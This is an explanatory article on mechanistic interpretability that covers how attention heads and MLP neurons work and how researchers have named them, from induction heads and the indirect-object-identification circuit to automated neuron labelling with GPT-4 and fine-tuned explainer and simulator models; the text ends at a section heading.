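# Describing attention heads and other transformer components in natural language at scale

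## What do attention heads and MLP layers do, and what counts as describing one?

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It consists of a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which transforms the information at each token separately. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which many papers call a "feed-forward network". Training sets the weights of all these parts, and nobody chooses what any one of them will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do by reverse-engineering the trained network.

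One line of work in that field attaches a short text to each part of a model, such as "copies names" or "responds to legal clauses". Researchers first wrote these descriptions by hand, and well-known names like "induction head" date from that period. Since 2023 they have increasingly used other language models to write the descriptions. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "component" only for units of the network itself, such as heads and neurons, and "abstraction" for things that researchers derive from the network's activity. A full set of component labels would list the model's parts, but whether it would also explain what the model does depends on what each label means. Understanding that requires knowing what the components compute.

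### One token's path through a layer

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a good model continues with "Rome". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. As the vector for "in" passes through the layers, every head and every MLP layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Components affect each other through the stream, which does no processing itself. A head in layer 30, for example, receives the output of layer 5 only as one term in the sum. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final sum by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total of the results.

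An attention head at "in" multiplies the residual stream there by its query weights to get a query vector. It also multiplies the stream at "in" and at each earlier token by its key weights to get key vectors. The dot product of the query with a key is that token's raw score. For all tokens at once, the attention weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the number of entries in a query vector. The head also computes a value vector for each token, averages these vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the average by its output weights, and adds the result to the stream at "in".

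Elhage and colleagues noticed that these four sets of weights fall into two pairs. Leaving aside how models encode position, the query and key weights matter only through their product, and the value and output weights matter only through theirs. The query-key (QK) product determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) product determines what it writes when it attends there.

We can illustrate the split with invented numbers. We drop "The" and treat the rest as a three-token text. Query vectors have four entries, so √d is 2. Only two coordinates of the residual stream matter here. One raises the score of "Rome", and the other raises the score of "Paris".

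| Token attended to | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Vector from the OV part | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (3, 1) | (2.00, 0.67) |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| in | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| Sum | | | 1 | | (2.00, 0.91) |

Someone who knows only the QK part or only the OV part of a head knows very little about the other part. The head in this example pushes "Rome" up by 2.00 and "Paris" by 0.91. If we reverse the sign of the OV part, the attention weights stay the same, but the head writes (−2.00, −0.91) and pushes "Rome" down. If we instead keep the original OV part and change the QK part so that "is" gets the raw score of 4 and "Colosseum" gets 0, the OV part still produces the same vector for each token, but the head writes only (0.27, 0.33).

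Elhage and colleagues justify studying a head's QK and OV parts separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record every head's attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they analysed, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. They also found mistakes that models make because of this split. In a one-layer model, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK part can link "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV part can link "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither can depend on all three words of a phrase.

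The MLP layer comes next and works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector. For each neuron, the layer takes the dot product of the residual stream with the input vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function (roughly, one that cuts off negative numbers) to get the neuron's activation. If the activation is 3, the layer adds three times the output vector to the stream, and if it is 0, the neuron adds nothing. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole layer as a sum of output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

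The nonlinear function also makes it reasonable to describe neurons one by one. It acts on each neuron's value separately, so single neurons are more likely than other directions to mean something on their own. The residual stream has no such preferred directions. If it were rotated, along with all the weights that read from or write to it, the model would behave the same, so its individual coordinates are poor candidates for a label.

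### Reading an output as words

The final logits come from a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can split them into one term per component. Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix gives that head's own contribution to the score of every token in the vocabulary. (The model rescales the stream just before this step, and the calculation has to treat that scale as fixed.) Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. For the head in the table, the contribution to "Rome" is 2.00. A neuron's contribution is its activation times its output vector times the unembedding matrix. The researcher can then list the tokens that the component promotes most and look for a theme.

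*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) estimates what a head does from its weights, without running the model on any text. The method multiplies the head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other. Each entry of the resulting table estimates how strongly the head promotes token t when it attends to token s. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for one head has 2.5 billion entries.

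Vocabulary projection captures only a component's direct effect on the output. A head in an early layer may write information that later heads use but that corresponds to no word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the method becomes less reliable the further a component is from the unembedding.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers can find out what depends on a component by ablating it. They replace its output with zeros, its average output over many texts, or its output on another text, and measure how much worse the model's answer gets. Zeros are the crudest choice because a component may never normally output zero, in which case the later layers get a sum unlike any that real text produces.

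Activation patching is the more controlled version. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with the Colosseum prompt in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's output replaced by the saved one, and measures how the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so a change in the scores points to a component that handles *which* landmark it is. If "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaced the Louvre prompt, the same procedure would locate components that handle the language.

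Patching the wrong prompt's activation into the right run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching the right activation into the wrong run tests whether it is sufficient. But knocking out one head changes nothing if another can do the job alone, and restoring one head changes nothing if the job takes both.

Redundancy of this sort is common enough to distort ablation results. When a researcher removes a head, later components often compensate for part of its missing contribution, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the remaining 0.3. A small ablation effect therefore does not prove that the head did nothing.

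### Polysemanticity, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A component is polysemantic if it responds to, or does, several unrelated things. A neuron might be active on both legal clauses and recipes, and a head might both copy names in a story and match brackets in code. No short description of such a component is complete, and a researcher who looks at only a few texts may describe one use and miss the others.

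Superposition is one proposed cause. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that networks represent features, or properties of the input, as directions in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that uses these can store more features than it has neurons, but the features interfere with each other. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. When one is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes this error. When two are active at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, that is, rarely active. It also spreads each feature over several neurons, so that each neuron responds to several features.

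A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network trained on the model's activations to separate such features. It converts an activation vector z into a longer list h of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds z as a sum of "dictionary" vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by its entry in h. In the basic version, training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁, where ẑ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activation, which pushes most entries of h to zero, and α sets the balance between the two. Researchers can then label these features instead of neurons. However, the features are components of the SAE, not of the original model, and the SAE reproduces the model's activations with some error.

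### Three claims in one label

Labelling a head "Italian landmarks" could mean that it attends to the names of Italian landmarks, that it writes something about them into the residual stream, or that the model needs it to answer questions about them. Each claim needs its own evidence. Attention weights or activations recorded on text can show where a component attends or when it acts, vocabulary projection can show what it writes, and ablation or patching can show how the model's behaviour suffers without it.

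Most methods describe one of the three. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, have a language model write short Python programs that reproduce a head's attention weights. These programs describe where the head attends but not what it writes. Elhelo and Geva's method describes the OV part but not where the head attends. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes neurons by the text on which they are active, and gives an example of what this omits. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and "active on full stops" would be true in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests separately for when a neuron is active and what it does, with one test for whether it is active on all and only the texts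 that mention a concept, and another for whether it has a causal role in how the model handles that concept.

An accurate description of where a head attends may not explain what the model uses the head for. Suppose a head puts 98% of its attention on the first token of every text. The description "attends to the first token" is then nearly perfect, and a test on new text would confirm it. Suppose also that the OV part produces a vector of length 0.01 for the first token and at most 1 for any other token. The head's output then has length at most 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.03. If the residual stream has length 10, the head changes it by at most about 0.3%, so the model would most likely behave the same without the head. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the attention pattern that the model relies on this head to keep track of how the text began.

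Heads like this are common in real models. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere, and a token with a near-zero value vector is a harmless place for it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing single heads from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and testing the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing the heads that attended most to the first token consistently made little difference to the scores. Hayes and colleagues likewise concluded that the heads their programs imitate best are largely sinks that one could almost remove. However, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a small trained model in which the sink token has a value vector of normal size and passes real content on to the other tokens. On an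 attention map, a head that uses this kind of sink can look the same as one that contributes almost nothing.

A label for what a component writes can mislead in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons and other directions in four models whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then tested which ones affect the model's judgment of whether a statement is true or false. One or two neurons per model accounted for more than half of the effect. Some of the others had no measurable effect and some pushed against the verdict, although the words they promoted or suppressed looked just as relevant.

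### How many components there are

Checking even one of these claims takes time, and large models have too many components to check by hand. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and a patient team can get through all 144. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads, although *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) specifies only eight sets of key and value weights per layer, each shared by eight heads.

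Neurons are far more numerous. OpenAI counted 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80 × 28,672, or about 2.3 million. According to *DeepSeek V4 Technical Details* (2026), a single layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, has 384 alternative MLP blocks with 3,072 neurons each, or about 1.2 million neurons in total. Its attention is also harder to describe. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that some layers compress the keys and values fourfold along the text, so a head there no longer picks out single tokens.

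At ten minutes per neuron, one person working full time would need about 25 years to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL and about 190 years for Llama 3.1 70B.

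## How did researchers name the first attention heads?

Researchers were naming attention heads well before they had language models to help, because a model has far fewer heads than neurons and it is easy to plot where a head attends. Many of the early names came from grammar. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined the encoder of translation models, the half that reads the source sentence. They found that the most important heads had consistent roles, which often made linguistic sense. Their pruning method removed these specialised heads last. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality that runs to 100, by only 0.15. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, likewise found that trained models can do without many of their heads,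 and that some layers need only one.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT, a Google model that reads a passage in both directions. They found heads that attend to the direct objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns, or other mentions of the same person or thing. Naming a head by what it attends to describes only its QK part.

### How an induction head works

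Elhage and colleagues, whose framework separated the QK and OV parts, also found a type of head for which they could explain both parts. They called it an induction head. It continues repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" it raises the score of B.

Take the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to her mother. Ada", and treat each word as one token. The work needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Lovelace" attends one token back, to "Ada". It adds a vector to the stream at "Lovelace" that records which token came before.
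2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" computes a query from "Ada". Its keys depend on the record that the first head left, so the key at "Lovelace" matches the query and gets a high score. What "Lovelace" itself means hardly matters for this match.
3. The OV part of the induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Lovelace".

The weights of large models are much harder to read, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour. They feed the model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot rely on phrases common in training.

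A behavioural definition can cover more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism that gives the same result, in which an earlier head copies the *position* of the first "Ada" to the second, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The definition also includes heads that do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that met the definition also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task, where a month and an animal meant 0, a month and a fruit meant 1, and so on.

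### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Language models predict text better the more of it they have already read. Olsson and colleagues measured this "in-context learning" as the loss (the penalty for poor predictions) at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed during the same short window. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-head mechanism, did not form induction heads or show the jump.

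Both changes could have a common cause, so the team altered the architecture. They replaced the key at token j with a mixture of that token's key and the previous token's, σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁, where α is learned and σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. A single layer can then match on the preceding token without relying on another head. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

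The team also removed heads one at a time. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. For the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
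| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also named the most compelling alternative, that large models form other multi-head mechanisms at the same time and that these contribute more.

A year later, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found a candidate by studying "few-shot" prompts, which show a model several solved examples of a task and then a new case. It identified heads whose output carries a compact representation of the task. Adding this output while the model processes another prompt makes it perform the task there. Many of these function-vector heads attend to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would, but several show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

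Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head a function-vector score. For example, a prompt might pair ten countries with their capitals and then ask about Peru. The researchers average a head's output over many such prompts, shuffle the capitals so that the examples no longer teach the task, and insert the average output into the shuffled run. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of "Lima".

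The researchers took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two lists had no head in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated, since a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when the researchers left in place any that were also top function-vector heads, the damage in models above a billion parameters was about the same as for random heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy badly. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

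The ranking reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the difference between early and late loss. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. The original evidence therefore largely holds for what it measured, but extending it to few-shot tasks was a mistake. Induction heads remain essential for tasks that consist of repeating patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fell to chance on synthetic token sequences when the outputs of their induction heads were set to zero. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

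Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through training and saw induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no head changed in the opposite direction. A name given to one of these heads at step 5,000 would have been wrong by the end of training. The researchers favor the explanation that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also considered that these heads might do both jobs, but that fits poorly with their finding that removing function-vector heads with little induction still harms the model.

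Researchers now have a mathematical theory of how induction heads form, at least in simplified models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that training on a minimal task stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

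### Seven kinds of head in one sentence

Researchers named induction heads for their behavior on random tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead studied how GPT-2 small handles one kind of English sentence, and named each head for its role in the task, called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

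The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching. It replaces only what one head passes directly to a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's query, and not what reaches the target through other heads. They took the replacement from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The circuit they found works as follows, from input to output.

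Three *duplicate-token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write where it stood.

Two *previous-token heads* and four *induction heads* get the same information in another way. The previous-token heads record at "went" that "John" came before it, and at the second "John" the induction heads find that record and attend to "went". In ordinary text, this would promote "went" as the next word. Here, later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to its first position. The researchers did not work out how this second use works, so the established name "induction head" was correct but did not explain what the heads were doing in this task.

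Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) act at the final "to". They attend mostly to the second "John" and write a vector that changes the queries of the next group of heads, so that those heads attend less to "John". This vector could carry the name or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences. Let P be 1 if the position is right and −1 if it is reversed, and let T be 1 if the name is right, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. The logit difference is then roughly 2.31P + 0.99T. With the position reversed and the name right, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99. The model therefore prefers "John" in this case, which indicates that the heads mainly pass on the position.

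Three *name mover heads*, also acting at the token "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The team tested this label by passing names through each head's OV part and the unembedding matrix. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two *negative name mover heads* attend in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculated that these heads hedge against confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.

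The team discovered eight *backup name mover heads* after removing all three name movers, which reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads had taken over their role, possibly because training with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, encourages redundancy. Before the removal, four of the eight resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. The team chose the cut-off for counting a head as a backup name mover arbitrarily.

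The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. They left the MLP layers intact, though the model cannot do the task if it loses every MLP layer after the first.

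The 87% is less informative than it looks because errors can cancel. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, scored better, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Removing the two negative heads from the 26 raises the logit difference to 4.07, which offsets the loss of heads that increase it. The team therefore added a harder test that removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The two stayed close when the team removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, so the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

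The explanation did pass one test on new text. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, then repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should cause errors. When "Mary had a good day" was inserted before the last sentence, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. With the same sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly to compare its findings with the known heads. But the circuit is so well known that it is a poor test of automated methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and their roles, but attributes the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. A system built on such a model could appear to discover the circuit when it is only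 reproducing what the model learned in training.

### Copy suppression

One of the two negative name movers is head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined what it does on ordinary text. In the example "All's fair in love and", earlier layers raise the probability of repeating "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's function is therefore not specific to names. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" as it would any other word that the model is about to repeat.

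The researchers checked the two halves of this description separately. For the OV part, they calculated what the head writes when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. In 84.7% of cases, the token was among the ten that the head suppresses most. For the QK part, they used a query representing a confident prediction of one token, and in 95.7% of cases the head matched that token most strongly.

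They then measured how much of the head's effect the description covers. They stripped the head of everything except copy suppression, so that it could act only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict, and could only lower the score of the token it was attending to. Let D(stripped) be the average change in the model's output probabilities (the KL divergence) when the stripped head replaces the real one, and D(removed) the change when the average of the head's direct effect replaces the actual effect. The share explained is 1 − D(stripped)/D(removed), which was 76.9% on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Where the head matters most, the share rose to 88.1%.

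No other description in this section has a comparable figure for a whole head on general text. This description still leaves almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, and it does not predict exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a word. It replaced two narrower names. The head also ranks first in GPT-2 small for what Olsson and colleagues had called "anti-copying", or suppressing the continuation of a repeated random sequence. The head had seemed specialised for each task because each task showed only part of its behaviour.

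### Successor heads

Whereas *Copy Suppression* investigated what a given head does, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched many models for heads that perform a chosen task, moving one step along an ordered sequence. To test a head, they run a token such as "Monday" through the embedding and the first MLP layer, then through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. The head passes for that token if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. They call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half the tokens in eight sequences, including numbers, months, days and letters.

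The team found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. A head could get most of the way to the threshold on numerals alone, because 200 of the 294 tokens on the published list are the numerals from 1 to 200 (not counting variants such as a leading space). The best heads do seem to use a more general representation. In Pythia-1.4B, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the input to the strongest successor head and found features for the last digit of a number. A simple classifier trained to read last digits from numerals also gave the right position for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences, such as "February" or "third".

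The test uses only the OV part of the heads, so the researchers also examined training text. They found that the heads helped predict, for example, the next number in a list, but also had unrelated functions.

### Gaze heads and image heads

By 2024, researchers had named enough heads to fill a survey. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, sorted them into four stages modelled on human thought: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing the answer. The survey is convenient, but the heads in it were identified with different tests, so similar names don't necessarily refer to the same heads.

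Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text and has 1,152 heads in its language part. They showed it six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is its attention to the panel being asked about, averaged over the six questions. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. Forcing these heads to attend to a chosen panel made the model describe that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Doing the same to random heads from the later layers gave 14.6%.

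Earlier researchers had named "image heads", which attend unusually strongly to the image as a whole. The top ten gaze heads and the top ten image heads do not overlap, and the top 100 of each share 43 heads, compared with about nine expected by chance. The choice of test affects how well steering works, especially for short lists. Steering the top ten gaze heads brought the model to the chosen panel 45.3% of the time, against 10.0% for the top ten image heads. With 100 heads of each kind, the figures were 83.1% and 69.0%.

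A follow-up narrowed the meaning of the name further. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) separates several steps in such a task, including linking the parts of the image, reading off the relevant one and choosing the language of the answer. The published top 100 includes 23 of the 32 heads it assigns to the reading step and none of the 16 that choose the language. The ranking also depends on the images used. When the researchers recalculated the gaze score on their own pictures, the top 100 included six of the 18 heads involved in linking and lookup, up from three in the published list.

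### What the names cost

Each team's size and work give some idea of how much effort it took to name a head, though working hours are hard to compare.

| Name | Team and work | Inputs behind the name |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Olsson and colleagues: 26 authors, 34 models, over 50,000 head ablations | Repeated random tokens |
| Function-vector head, as compared in 2025 | Yin and Steinhardt: two authors, 12 models | 26 few-shot tasks to find the heads, 19 to test them |
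| The seven IOI classes | Wang and colleagues: five authors, one model | 15 sentence templates, 100 English first names |
| Copy suppression | McDougall and colleagues: five authors, mainly one head, with support from a summer research programme | General web text |
| Successor head | Gould and colleagues: four authors, a weight-based score for every head | Eight ordered sequences, then training text |
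| Gaze head | Gandikota and Bau: two authors, about 3,000 model runs on one GPU to find the heads | 500 comic strips, then photographs |

A computer can calculate the successor and gaze scores for every head in a model without anyone inspecting the heads individually, but someone has to think of each behaviour before it can be scored. A head that does something nobody has thought to test for scores low on every existing measure and stays unnamed.

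## How are MLP neurons labelled automatically?

Automatic labelling began with neurons because their behaviour is easy to record. A neuron has one activation value at each token, so its response to a text is a row of numbers. A language model can take this row alongside the text and guess what the tokens with high values have in common. An attention head produces much more to summarise, because it has a weight for every pair of tokens and writes a vector at each token.

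### Keys and values

A label may cover only what activates a neuron or only what the neuron does when active. In papers from 2021 and 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as key-value memories. A neuron's input vector is the key, which detects a pattern in the residual stream, and its output vector is the value, which promotes certain tokens.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes words related to war. Neither fact explains the feature alone, but together they suggest that it helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

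Neurons in newer models such as Llama 3.1 need two labels, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. Each neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where x is the residual stream and SiLU is a smooth function that maps negative numbers to values near zero. The first factor mostly controls whether the neuron is active, and the second can make the activation negative. At an activation of −3, the layer subtracts three times the neuron's output vector, which suppresses the tokens the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) shows a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with its highest activations on phrases like "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and its most negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound.

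### The explainer and the simulator

The method that most later work builds on comes from OpenAI, which in 2023 used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It works as follows for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the five excerpts that contain the highest values.
2. Show these excerpts to an *explainer*, here GPT-4, as a list of tokens with their activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Ask it for a short description of what the neuron looks for.
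3. Give the description to a *simulator*, also GPT-4, along with further excerpts but without their activations. The simulator predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token. If it considers 6 and 8 equally likely, the prediction is 7.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

The excerpts for scoring include random text as well as text that strongly activates the neuron. Otherwise, a label that fits almost any text could score well.

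The following invented example scores two candidate labels for one neuron on a text of five tokens.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "legal terms" | Prediction from "actions and the people who take them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| judge | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| denied | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| appeal | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Score | | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The real activations average 3, so their deviations from the average are −3, 5, −2, −3 and 3. The predictions from the label "legal terms" average 4 and deviate by −4, 3, 1, −4 and 4. Multiplying the deviations token by token and adding the products gives 49. The squared deviations sum to 56 for the real values and 58 for the predictions, so the correlation is 49/√(56 × 58) = 0.86. For the other label, the same calculation gives 8/√(56 × 56) = 0.14. Doubling every prediction would not change either score, because correlation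 does not depend on scale.

OpenAI found descriptions that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300. Choi and colleagues report that the average score was 0.151 and that the most common scores in most layers were close to zero. The typical label was therefore about as good as the second one in the table. A correlation of 0.151 means the predictions account for only about 2% of the variation in the neuron's activations.

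OpenAI noted that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans, and that explanation scores fell as the explained model got larger. It found that scores rose when it used a more capable explainer, or when it asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and had it revise the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

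A low score has at least three possible causes. The explainer may have missed the pattern, the simulator may have misapplied a good description, or the neuron may do something that no short description can capture. Later methods address different parts of this problem.

### Labels for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Cost was the first obstacle to producing better labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million SAE features in GPT-2 with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each. At that price, it is hard to try several labels per neuron and keep the best.

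Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, made this affordable by training smaller models for both jobs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, so that it outputs activations directly from a description. For the explainer, they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The explainer is given 10 to 20 excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted, a format that led to better labels than OpenAI's lists of numbers. For each neuron, they sampled 25 descriptions and kept the one with the highest simulator score.

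The candidate descriptions for a single neuron can vary widely. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, one description mentioned technical information and official documentation and scored 0.01. Another mentioned stability and reliability and scored 0.08. A third listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. The second description was apparently based on the meaning of words like "stable", but the neuron was responding to their spelling. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made the labels worse, possibly because it made the candidates less varied.

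The project labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons, with separate labels for positive and negative activations. The explainer cost $15,951 and the simulator $5,174, or about 4.6 cents per neuron in total. For comparison, one of the researchers took six hours to label 100 neurons by hand.

The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, but the comparison was not quite even. The human could check labels against the simulator and revise them, but tried only about three per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions much like those it was scoring. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the same labels averaged 0.38 and 0.34, a drop of more than a third. The difference between 0.61 and OpenAI's 0.151 therefore doesn't show that labels had become four times as good. It is safer to conclude that an automatic label is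 now about as good as a careful person's first few attempts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The explainer and the score both depend mostly on the excerpts with the highest activations. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons that strongly influence an answer can have activations outside this top range, where the label may not apply. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

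### What a neuron promotes

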